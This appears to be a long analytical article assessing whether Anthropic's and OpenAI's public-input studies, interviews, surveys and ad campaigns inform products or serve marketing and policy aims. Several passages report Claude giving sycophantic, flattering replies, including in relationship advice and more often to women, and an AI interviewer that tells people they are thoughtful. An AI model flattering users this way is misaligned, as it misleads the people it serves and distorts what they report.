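But both figures could be accurate, since one is a share of people and the other a share of tasks. Suppose 13 of 20 people use AI collaboratively for 55% of their tasks, and the other seven do so for 32%. If they all do the same number of tasks, 65% of them can truthfully say that their use is mainly collaborative, even though only 47% of all the tasks are collaborative. Some people may also use Claude for finished drafts and another company's chatbot for discussion.

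Anthropic suggested that people may have described the habits they would like to have, which is also plausible. Most of the professionals mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, and saying that AI helps with a task sounds more respectable than saying that AI does it. But people might say the same to a human interviewer or on a form, so the gap is poor evidence that Claude in particular distorted their answers.

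Anthropic's later privacy terms allow it to match interviews with usage data from the same people, in summarised form, which would remove the difference between the samples. Counting each person once, by the kind of use that makes up most of their tasks, would remove the difference between counting people and counting tasks. Any remaining gap would have to come from work outside the chat or from how people describe themselves.

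### Why satisfied participants prove little

In the pilot, 97.6% of participants were satisfied with the interview, half gave it the top score, and 99% said they would recommend the format. These figures suggest that the interviews were pleasant and the software worked, but they are weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

Only people who reached the end could give a rating, and they had signed up for small paid tasks, so few are likely to have disliked being asked questions. They had also spent 15 minutes with an interviewer that tends to tell people they are thoughtful. Someone whose casual remark about email had become a wish for family time might feel very well understood. Without a comparison group, there is also no way to tell whether a human or a questionnaire would have scored as highly. In the 2024 test by Wuttke and colleagues, respondents gave the AI and human interviewers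 the same average satisfaction rating, 3.8, even though they found the AI much less interesting and were less willing to repeat the experience.

Anthropic also asked whether the conversation had captured people's thoughts, which is more relevant but still measures only their impression. A firmer test is whether people would give the same answers later. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant describes rereading their transcript after three months and being surprised at how little their thinking had changed, which is reassuring but is only one person's experience.

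Researchers can also compare the answers with what people later do. Geiecke and Jaravel describe a study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which an AI asked people why they did or didn't invest in shares. Their answers predicted the choices they made in a follow-up survey eight months later. Anthropic could likewise go back to the people who wished for time with their families and ask whether using AI has helped them get home earlier.

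## What have the companies done with the answers?

The best evidence that a company runs these studies to learn is a later change in what it does. The clearest examples come from the earlier projects, in which companies asked people how a chatbot should behave and then changed a model or its rules. The interviews have led to less so far. Anthropic credits them with one new feature in Claude and one large follow-up study, but most of its other statements about their influence describe what it intends to do.

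### Public input that reached a model

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. A model rates possible answers by how well they fit the constitution and learns to favor those that fit it better. Anthropic's staff wrote the first versions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the 2023 experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles instead.

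The organisers chose about 1,000 Americans to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. On Polis, a website for proposing and voting on short statements, the participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. The organisers left out statements that divided the groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

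Polis can score agreement across groups by multiplying, roughly, the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 90% of a group of 700 people agree with a statement, but 30% of the other 300 do. Overall support is 72%, but the score is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. A statement that 72% of each group supports scores 0.52. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the training of AI with legal reasoning, objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Looking for agreement across groups reduces this problem, but only for minorities large and united enough for Polis to detect as groups.

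Four people from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project then merged the statements and rewrote them as principles, which gave them some discretion. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and the public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well at language and maths. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* interprets this result as a step towards more democratic training.

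The public's model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. It is unclear whether the addition changed Claude's behaviour. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document explaining the values it wants Claude to have, so the influence of the disability rights principle is now hard to trace.

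OpenAI moved more slowly. Its ten grants in 2023 paid outside teams to test ways of consulting the public. One lesson was that people's opinions could change from day to day. In early 2024, the news site OODA Loop reported, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to gather public input and "encode" it into its products. A year later, OpenAI said it was running pilots in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules for the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

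In the larger exercise of August 2025, participants ranked alternative answers to the same prompts, and OpenAI had a model rank them according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company adopted some changes based on the disagreements. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, the remaining disagreements were about content boundaries and political engagement. OpenAI kept its limits on political content tailored to individuals, citing the risk of targeting people on a large scale. On sexual content for adults, it agreed with participants in principle but said it needed more research first. The refusal on political content is easy to defend, but it shows that OpenAI treats public input as advice.

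A revised Model Spec doesn't change ChatGPT until OpenAI trains its models to follow it. The company tests how well they do, and in February 2025 it reported that they had improved significantly since May 2024 but still had a lot of room to improve. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### What changed after the interviews

The best-documented result of Anthropic's interviews is Reflect, a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) says that users it interviewed often wanted to understand how AI fits into daily life, including how often to use it and which tasks to leave to a human. Reflect summarises a person's topics and busiest hours, and it sometimes asks what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster. People can also set quiet hours or break reminders, both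 of which they can dismiss.

Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, gave a similar account in Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*. Linthicum said Reflect came out of a recent study in which participants expressed both optimism and anxiety about AI. The dashboard didn't yet show how long people spent with Claude, partly because Anthropic hadn't been tracking a number its product team "didn't want to maximize".

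The connection to the interviews is plausible but weak. None of the published categories in the 81,000-person study is a wish for guidance on how much to use AI, although the worries about losing autonomy and mental sharpness come close. Anthropic also had examples to copy. Phones have had screen-time dashboards for years, and Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) makes that comparison in its headline. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, before Anthropic's interviews began.

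Some critics see Reflect as a way to keep customers. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* relays an argument from TechCrunch that a list of everything Claude has done for you makes it seem indispensable. Reflect also recommends features such as Projects, which store a person's material, making it harder to switch to a rival. Anthropic could have had both motives for building Reflect. It could provide better evidence by publishing whether people who turn on the reminders then use Claude less.

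Other changes and promises that Anthropic has connected with the interviews, or that answer complaints made in them, are harder to credit to what people said:

| Change or promise | Connection with the interviews | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | Anthropic says it answers a common theme | Launched in July 2026 as a beta version |
| Study of users' wellbeing | Anthropic announced it as the next interview study | Published in December 2026 |
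| Less flattery in relationship advice | Participants complained of flattery, but Anthropic cites research on usage logs | Measured in Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Help for scientists and non-profits | Anthropic cites people's hopes for cures and better education | Work through an existing programme |
| Research on AI's economic effects | Anthropic calls people's worries "signals" for new research | An economics report in April 2026, with further work promised |
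| Work with artists, scientists and teachers | Anthropic described it alongside the pilot | Partnerships that the pilot's results didn't create |

About 11% of participants in the 81,000-person study complained that AI was too agreeable. Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. But the company connects this improvement with training data from its research on the guidance people seek from Claude, which began with about 639,000 conversations. The interviews may have made the problem seem more urgent, but Anthropic could use the conversation logs to identify which conversations went wrong.

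The partnerships around the pilot are similar. Anthropic listed as partners museums such as Tate, scientists it had given grants to, and the American Federation of Teachers, with which it planned to train 400,000 teachers. It shared some findings about its own engineers with the teachers, and they discussed how both sides wanted work to change. Anthropic used interviews in these discussions, but this use did not change Claude.

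Anthropic also wrote that the larger study "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing". This may well be true, but it's almost impossible to check, because a company that hears its plans were right will carry on as before. Stronger evidence that Anthropic learned from the interviews would be a plan it dropped because of them, or a new feature that nobody at the company had wanted before them.

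### A follow-up study of wellbeing

The wellbeing study is the clearest case of Anthropic doing what it said it would after the interviews. In March 2026 the company promised to find out whether Claude was improving people's lives in the ways they wanted. The study's questionnaire measured satisfaction with life, sense of competence, self-knowledge and closeness to other people. 新智元 reports that the participants were active, paying users and that the measures came from self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they feel capable, free to choose and connected to others.

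The participants seemed about as satisfied with life as the general public. 钛媒体's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？*, a Chinese account of the 47-page report, says 70% rated their lives as good or very good, close to the World Values Survey results. Claude classified 80% of them as positive about AI, so they may have been more enthusiastic about it than the typical Claude user.

Anthropic also measured what it calls intentionality, or how far people use AI deliberately and feel in control of it. Although 86% said their use was a considered choice, 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit when they didn't need it. The link between wellbeing and deliberate use is based on these scores. Time spent chatting, the number of conversations and the number of active days had almost no relationship with wellbeing. Even the heaviest 1% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, though that group was small.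 Heavier users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life.

Between March and September, only the sense of competence changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27, three times the overall drop. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline, and people who used Claude more felt slightly more capable. The timing may have mattered, because many young people start a course or a job in September.

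Separate interviews with 535 people about their skills were more positive. About 80% said they had improved or gained a skill, and 15% said a skill had deteriorated. But 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI. For example, someone who can now build an app with Claude may have learned to program or only how to ask Claude for an app. Anthropic suggested that people were beginning to count AI's abilities as their own, which could explain why those who reported losing a skill didn't rate their overall competence significantly lower.

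Anthropic launched its Reflect dashboard between the study's two questionnaires. Overall intentionality didn't change significantly, but people agreed less in September that they controlled their use of AI and that using it was a considered choice. These results don't show that Reflect was working, though perhaps few of the respondents had tried it.

### Does the manner of use matter more than the amount?

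According to Anthropic's summary of the study, wellbeing was more strongly associated with how people approach AI than with how much they use Claude. This finding suits a company that sells access to Claude. If the amount of use doesn't matter, the company has no reason to encourage people to cut down, and the remedy for bad habits is to use the product more skilfully.

An hour spent debugging a program with a chatbot is plainly different from an hour spent brooding with it over a break-up, but adding up hours treats them as the same. Anthropic also published findings a company would prefer to avoid, such as the drop in young people's confidence. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations with Claude contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6% of men's. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic attributed partly to its work on the problem.

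The comparison between manner and amount of use is uneven, however, because people rated their own wellbeing and intentionality, while software measured their use. Someone in a good mood may give higher ratings for both wellbeing and intentionality. If mood accounts for a fifth of the variation in each rating and the two have nothing else in common, they will still have a correlation of 0.2. Logged use, which mood doesn't affect in this example, will have no correlation with wellbeing. Age could add to the problem. The average intentionality score rose from 3.54 among the youngest adults to 4.50 among people aged 65 and over, so if older people are also more content, the two scores will tend to rise together.

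Claude's logs also record only the use of Claude, so a person who spends one hour with it and four with ChatGPT would count as a light user. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did change how much people used AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became somewhat less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. Most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, and during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to a chatbot.

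In Anthropic's interviews about relationships, 48% of 578 people said AI had changed nothing, and only 7% said they now turned to it instead of asking others for help. Perhaps many people don't notice the conversations they no longer have. The two studies can both be right, since giving up AI is different from using it a little less, and Anthropic didn't measure the same outcomes. Comparing different people can also hide a real effect. If people in sociable jobs use Claude more, the time they spend with others at work could hide any loneliness it causes. But Zhao and colleagues give a good reason not to conclude from Anthropic's study that the amount of use is harmless.

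Some coverage presented Anthropic's findings as causal, though the company had reported only a link. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) said in its headline that the way people use AI "influences" wellbeing more than the time they spend on it.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic was most open about its smallest interview study, a pilot from which it released all 1,250 transcripts. For the 81,000-person study, it published an appendix on its methods and a "Quote Wall" of selected quotations that readers can filter by region, hope or worry. It removed the names of other companies' AI products from people's answers, so readers can't tell which complaints were about Claude. PulseAugur, an AI news aggregator, reports that OpenAI also released the dataset from its public-input exercise.

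Publishing more transcripts would make the coding easier to check, but it would also endanger privacy. In January 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li showed that AI models with web search could link six of the pilot's 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. People in the larger study talked about illness, war and bereavement, so there is good reason not to publish their full transcripts. Anthropic could instead let a few outside researchers read them under supervision.

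Anthropic has tried something like this with usage data. In the pilot programme it described in August 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could object to their results only over privacy, confidentiality, accuracy or the risk of helping people misuse Claude, and the groups were otherwise free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Stanford's team found, for instance, that over half of conversations involved consequential work, such as legal or financial questions, which earlier research had suggested people mostly handled themselves.

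The researchers' independence had limits. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but saw only the categories and percentages. They couldn't read the conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic also removed or altered a small number of categories that described how people got around its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the samples excluded business customers, and the programming data came only from people who had let the company use their data for improvements. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

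Later interviews may be easier to share. Anthropic treated the December 2025 answers as product feedback, and Anthropic has broader terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026:

| | December 2025 | After 23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see a person's answers | Anthropic staff who need to | Also selected outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, within the choices the person makes |
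| Link with use of Claude | Analysis with account data, in anonymised form | Answers may be joined to aggregated summaries of the person's use |
| Several interviews by one person | No mention | Anthropic may compare them over time |
| Storage | Up to five years | No period on the help page |

The new terms permit much of what independent checking requires, but participants also have to agree to more. Someone who agrees to talk about work may not expect a company to compare their answers with summaries of what they type in their own time. Access for journalists is also a mixed benefit, because Anthropic selects which journalists get it, and they can receive a moving story without the less moving ones collected alongside it.

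Under the December terms, the interviewer could draw on people's earlier conversations with Claude if they had turned on its memory. This might have led to better follow-up questions, but it also means the interviewer could have had a lot of background on one person and none on another who gave the same answer.

Anthropic has corrected its reporting at least once. The day after publishing the 81,000-person study, it changed "people" to "interviewees" in the claim that "67% of people view AI positively", which removed the article's clearest overstatement.

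### Is it participation if the company decides?

Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that asking citizens for their views means little unless they gain some power over the outcome. She described eight rungs of participation, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation, including attitude surveys, on the fourth rung because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues similarly warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, in which a company uses people's involvement to make its product look legitimate.

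Anthropic's interviews are consultation at most. Participants didn't choose the questions or the categories, and they have no vote on what Claude does next. *Collective Constitutional AI* gave the public more influence, because people wrote the rules and Anthropic trained a model on them, but the company still decided which model to sell. OpenAI began its account of public input by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, yet it made the final decision about which of the public's views to adopt.

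One reply is that it isn't clear who else should hold the power. A thousand Americans can't speak for users in 159 countries, or Claude's users for a translator who has lost work to it. The concern that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises about majority rule would also be more serious if the votes were binding. And companies remain responsible for what their models do, so they have a reason to keep a veto over, for example, a popular rule that would make a model dangerous.

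These are good arguments against handing control to a survey sample, but they don't justify letting the company ignore whatever it likes without explanation. A company could announce in advance how much support a proposal needs, then either adopt each proposal that reaches the threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. In 2025, OpenAI published its reasons for some of its refusals. Anthropic has promised, through Hard Questions, to report its actions publicly, but it hasn't given the people who ask the questions any say over those actions.

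## Are the studies marketing?

Anthropic has used its studies in marketing, citing both the 81,000-person study and the Anthropic Public Record when it launched an advertising campaign in July 2026. But people who dismiss the studies as marketing usually mean more than that, and their objections differ.

### Purpose, slant and reuse

The most serious charge is that a company runs a study to promote itself and wouldn't have run it otherwise. Evidence for this might be that a marketing team commissioned the research, or that nobody in the company could act on the answers. Internal messages would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them.

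A milder charge is that the researchers do want to learn, but the company slants the findings by publishing only the flattering results or putting them first. An outsider could show this by finding results the company left out, or by analysing the same answers and reaching a gloomier conclusion.

The mildest charge is that marketing staff later take what they like from honest research. An advertisement that cites a study is enough to prove this kind of reuse.

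Suppose a supermarket asks 1,000 shoppers about its opening hours, then reuses the survey for a poster announcing that 90% of them like the shop. If half of them also said the prices were too high and the supermarket left this out of the published results, those results are slanted. If the supermarket had already fixed its hours and only wanted a number for the poster, the survey's purpose was promotion.

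### The Hard Questions campaign

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic launched Hard Questions with a film, a website and an invitation to send in "your hardest questions on AI". The advertising agency Mother made the film. *Mother's new Anthropic ad* (Hall, 2026) reports that the agency had just won a Grand Prix at the Cannes advertising festival for earlier Anthropic work. The credits in Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* list the brand as Claude, the product, and name a media agency. STALKR, the firm that found many of the film's pictures, describes the film in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) as part of "Keep Thinking", an existing Anthropic brand campaign.

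Anthropic ran the film during World Cup matches, including the quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes its opening shot of a burning house, followed by a voice asking whether AI can be trusted while software scans the faces in a crowd. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The film ends more cheerfully, with the line "There's hope in hard questions".

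For its campaign website, *There's hope in hard questions*, Anthropic travelled across the United States and recorded people's hopes and worries. Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness, asks whether AI will help make diagnosis quicker. Anthropic doesn't say on the site how it chose the speakers or how many people asked similar questions. It does say that it builds Claude so that people can answer hard questions of their own. The interviews may have taught the company something, but they look like material gathered for a campaign.

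Anthropic's July announcement clearly shows that the company reused its two large surveys for the campaign, but it is weak evidence of why the company ran them. Anthropic wrote that it had "been laying the groundwork" for the campaign, and listed the Public Record, the 81,000 interviews, dozens of in-person focus groups and its research on usage data. Read literally, this would mean that the surveys served the campaign from the start, but companies often describe earlier work as preparation for what they are doing now. Anthropic had finished collecting the answers for both surveys about seven months before the announcement, and had said in December 2025 that it wanted feedback to develop better products.

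Anthropic's wording is also slightly slanted. The company wrote that many people "are positively disposed to AI" and then that many "also hold serious concerns", without saying which group is larger. Polls suggest that the second group is larger in the United States.

### Has Anthropic reported back?

In return for the public's questions, Anthropic promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it was taking to address them, and to be clear about where it might fall short. The website already had a link labelled "See our progress so far" on launch day, before anyone's question could have changed anything.

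As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a report on the questions it received. The closest thing is its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year. In it, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals it chose, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading AI's benefits to everyone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees how well the company pursues its public mission, adds a closing commentary. The web page that introduces the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), doesn't mention Hard Questions.

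Five months isn't very long, and Anthropic set no deadline. Still, its software sorted tens of thousands of interviews into categories, so a first count of the questions it received should be easy. It could publish how many there were, what subjects they covered, and which ones it can't answer yet.

Anthropic could also easily keep the promise without learning anything, because all the "actions we're taking" could be ones it had started before anyone asked. Someone who wants to know who will slow or stop AI development might get a list of existing safety research. A more useful answer would name the person who can stop training a model and say when they would have to.

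The Public Benefit Report also uses the 81,000-person study. In the foreword, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei describes a lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare but began reading *Hamlet*, and a German engineer who finally built an add-on for the game World of Warcraft after planning it for a decade. She also mentions the Colombian who cooked with their mother and a South Korean who wants AI to give them back their time. Amodei offers these as examples of benefits, so they are naturally positive, but someone who reads about the study only in this passage won't learn that other participants described disappointment or harm.

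### How people reacted to the film

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "i thought this was satire" in a post that Landymore quotes. *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the backlash, says Altman added that he had kept checking whether the account was an imitation with a misspelt name. He runs Anthropic's main rival, so his low opinion of its advertising is weak evidence.

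Other people objected to turning the danger of AI into an image for a brand. One viral post mocked the idea of answering a question about stopping a dangerous superintelligence with "300 American gravestones for half a second". The criticism is fair, because viewers can't learn from half a second of headstones how likely the danger is or what the company would do about it, and the commercial advertises a product from one of the firms creating the risk. The cemetery isn't dishonest, though, since Anthropic's leaders do say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Сизов reports that some viewers were also appalled because the graves seemed to be in Arlington, the American military cemetery.

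Сизов calls this an old marketing approach, in which a brand takes responsibility for its industry's harm to show that it is best able to prevent or repair that harm. Landymore says more bluntly that Anthropic puts on "its most concerned face" so that people will see it as the good guy. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* makes a similar criticism and adds that the message clashes with how the public sees AI.

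Admirers liked the film for much the same reason others disliked it. The headline of Nield (2026), *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*, gives a fair idea of the range of opinion. Hall, writing for an advertising trade site, called the film "pretty captivating", scored it 8 on the site's creative scale and noted that Anthropic was willing to admit it wouldn't have all the answers. STALKR, a supplier with an interest in repeating praise, reports that the trade magazine Ad Age put the film first among five creative campaigns.

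In August, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win back the public's trust, and that most people find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive (reproduced on a blog by Willison, 2026). Yet curing diseases was the most popular hope in the Public Record. People may badly want a cure and still distrust a company that promises one. An advertiser who looked only at the poll might well have emphasized cures, but Amodei at least saw the danger in that.

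His remarks also help to explain the film, because a company that thinks cheerful advertising will fail has a commercial reason to broadcast people's fears. Creative Salon quoted a Mother executive as saying that an earlier "Keep thinking" film "reframes AI as the solution rather than another threat". Hard Questions starts with the threat and takes longer to present AI as the solution.

### The presentation of the 81,000-person study

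Anthropic presented the interviews partly as research and partly as a collection of human stories. Readers of the Quote Wall can choose to see only worries, which makes it somewhat different from the testimonials on a sales page. The article's title, however, is about what people "want from AI", and a different team could have written about what people fear from AI using the same interviews. That choice gives the study a mild slant, though Anthropic said openly that it was looking for a picture of AI going well.

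Anthropic has changed how it describes the study. In March 2026, it wrote that it believed the study was the largest qualitative study ever conducted. Its Societal Impacts page now calls it "the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind". This version drops "believed" and adds "of its kind", which makes the claim hard to dispute because hardly anyone else has had an AI interview people in 70 languages. By July, the company was writing that it had "surveyed" 81,000 users, a word that may make readers think of a poll.

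The large sample does little to make the percentages more accurate, but it advertises what Claude can do. Claude interviewed tens of thousands of people in a week and then sorted their answers. A business that wants to interview its own customers might find that more impressive than anything the participants said. This may be the study's most plausible commercial benefit, and it gives Anthropic little reason to distort the answers, because complaints demonstrate the interviewer as well as praise does.

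The advertising press made the research even harder to tell apart from the campaign. Hall wrote that the Public Record had surveyed "52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users", which merges a poll with a separate set of interviews. Creative Salon printed Anthropic's announcement almost word for word under its own byline and added the credits. ContentGrip's *Anthropic's new Claude film bets on "hard questions" as a brand stance* praised the film for using "survey-backed questions" to strengthen the brand.

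### How a survey became a favourable headline

In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on how people use Claude, based on usage data and a survey. The Indian news agency IANS wrote a story about the report, which Free Press Journal ran on 29 June under the headline *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026). The newspaper noted that it had written only the headline and that the rest came automatically from the agency.

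The story gives many favourable numbers. Among respondents, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. About 68% said they learned more with AI, and 57% felt that it had made their skills more valuable. There are some charming details too, such as requests for recipes running at 2.3 times their average at six in the evening. But the headline and the summary beneath it go further than the findings the story quotes:

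| What Anthropic found, according to the story | What the headline or summary tells readers |
|---|---|
| 93% of conversations produced "tangible outputs", which include explanations | 93% of conversations produced "useful outcomes" |
| The data come from people who already use Claude | "AI Adoption Soars" |
| Those who delegate most to AI are the most optimistic about their jobs | "Job Confidence", with heavy users "optimistic" |
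| Most respondents expect AI to affect their jobs significantly and soon | Nothing |

A chatbot that explains a tax rule wrongly has still produced an explanation, so it would count towards the 93% without being useful to anyone. The finding about optimism is also a comparison. If 30% of light users and 45% of heavy users felt secure in their jobs, heavy users would be more optimistic, but most of them still wouldn't feel secure.

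Further down, the agency writes that Anthropic "dismissed" the concern that delegating work to AI leads people to lose skills, because those who delegated more reported learning just as much. "Dismissed" overstates Anthropic's position, since in the next paragraph the agency quotes the company saying that these are self-assessments and "do not rule out skill erosion".

This is a single news story, but Europa Press did something similar with the wellbeing study when it reported a correlation as an influence. In both cases journalists exaggerated what the company had written. Still, Anthropic chose what to count, and an output measure that includes explanations was always likely to give a high number. A company can get favourable coverage from a careful report if the good news fits in a headline and the caveats don't. It could make journalists less likely to leave out the main caveat by putting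 it in the same sentence as the number.

### The wider charge of safety branding

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much broader attack on the company's image. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

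The signatories are an unusual coalition. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Their more specific charges are about Anthropic's actions. The Center for AI Safety says, for instance, that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, to remove its unilateral commitments to pause. It also says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

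*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release from the Center for AI Safety, argues that Anthropic's "safety" image doesn't match its attempt to build self-improving AI and consolidate power. The statement it accompanied doesn't mention surveys or interviews.

Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, criticised Anthropic's image in a radio interview that *On the Media* repeated after the stock-market listing. The introduction to WNYC's *How Anthropic Sells Itself as an 'Ethical' AI Company* describes the interview as a conversation about the company's rise and "narrative-building", and doesn't mention the surveys either.

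One could extend these criticisms to the studies. If a reputation for caution helps sell Claude and Anthropic's shares, a reputation for listening to the public presumably helps too. But this is an inference that the signatories haven't made. A company might oversell its commitment to safety and still count people's answers correctly, though good polling wouldn't excuse a broken safety pledge.

The listing may put more pressure on the research. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports critics' view that being a public company will test whether Anthropic keeps putting safety ahead of commercial success. An embarrassing study can now lower the company's share price. Anthropic has faced one small test so far. Its wellbeing study, published in December within weeks of the listing, included some unwelcome findings. But Anthropic had collected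 the answers before the listing, so studies it plans and carries out as a public company will be a better test.

### How well the replies work

One reply to these criticisms is that Anthropic has published many results that a publicist would have cut. The Public Record, for example, reported that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. The less likely a company focused on promotion would be to publish such results, the more strongly they suggest that the research has another purpose.

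Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a study's purpose is learning or promotion, and that a company that wants to learn would publish an awkward result 90% of the time. If a company that wants promotion would do so only 10% of the time, seeing the result should make the reader 90% confident that the purpose is learning:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9

But if the promoter would publish the bad news 60% of the time, because admitting it makes a company seem trustworthy, the reader should be only 60% confident.

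For fears about AI in general, Anthropic seems closer to the second case. It paid to broadcast those fears during the World Cup, so it's unlikely to have thought that reporting them in a survey would hurt the brand. But it's hard to imagine a commercial about the findings on Claude itself, such as the drop in young users' confidence or Claude's sycophantic replies. Those findings make it unlikely that promotion was the only purpose, though it may still have been one of them.

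The unfavourable findings Anthropic published do less to answer the charge of slant, because outsiders don't know what it left out. A company with 20 findings, half good news and half bad, could publish eight of the good ones and four of the bad. A third of its published findings would be unfavourable, which would look candid, but it would have held back six bad results and only two good ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but publishing some bad news can't rule it out.

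Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the company warned that the people in the 81,000-person study weren't typical, and that it soon corrected the article's clearest overstatement. Researchers who care about accuracy would do both, which counts against deliberate slant. This defense is weaker when the findings are reused, because the caveats tend to stay in the original article. The July announcement mentions 81,000 Claude users but not that they had volunteered through a pop-up, and the film includes no caveats.

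The remaining reply is that research can serve two aims. A hospital can use its waiting-time figures both to shorten queues and to attract patients, without making the figures less accurate. This answers the charge of reuse well, and perhaps completely if the advertising describes the research fairly. It also weakens the charge about purpose, because a company can want both publicity and information. But the two aims can conflict. If queues get longer, the hospital will still want the figures for its managers but not for its advertisements, and patients will find out only if it had already committed to publishing them.

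Anthropic could make the same kind of commitment before its next round of interviews by publishing its questions and the main comparisons it planned to make, and promising to report every result. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes letting outside groups choose their own questions about usage data, so the company has already given up some control over what it reports. The marketing department could still choose which quotations to feature, but readers who doubted them could check the full results.

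## Do the studies serve the companies' positions on regulation?

The Anthropic Public Record supports much of what Anthropic asks governments to do. It also shows demand for new legal liability and a general slowdown, neither of which the company has proposed. Anthropic connected the survey with its policy positions in June 2026, when it presented the results and then mentioned "several policy frameworks relevant to these findings".

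A poll can help a company in a policy dispute. The company can choose which answers people can give, show politicians that voters agree with it, and present itself as so attentive to the public that it needs little supervision.

### How to write a poll for a policy

TechNet, an association of technology executives, wants one national AI policy instead of differing state laws. For TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters that November whether they preferred a single national policy on AI development or 50 states mandating their own, "even if neither is exactly right". Voters couldn't answer that they wanted both or didn't know, and 71% chose the national policy.

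Each voter then answered 12 more questions, most of which gave reasons for national rules, such as competition with China. Only one included an argument for state laws. Morning Consult then repeated the original question, and support for a national policy rose to 75%, the figure TechNet used to publicise the poll. In June, the same method had raised support from 71% to 76% in TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

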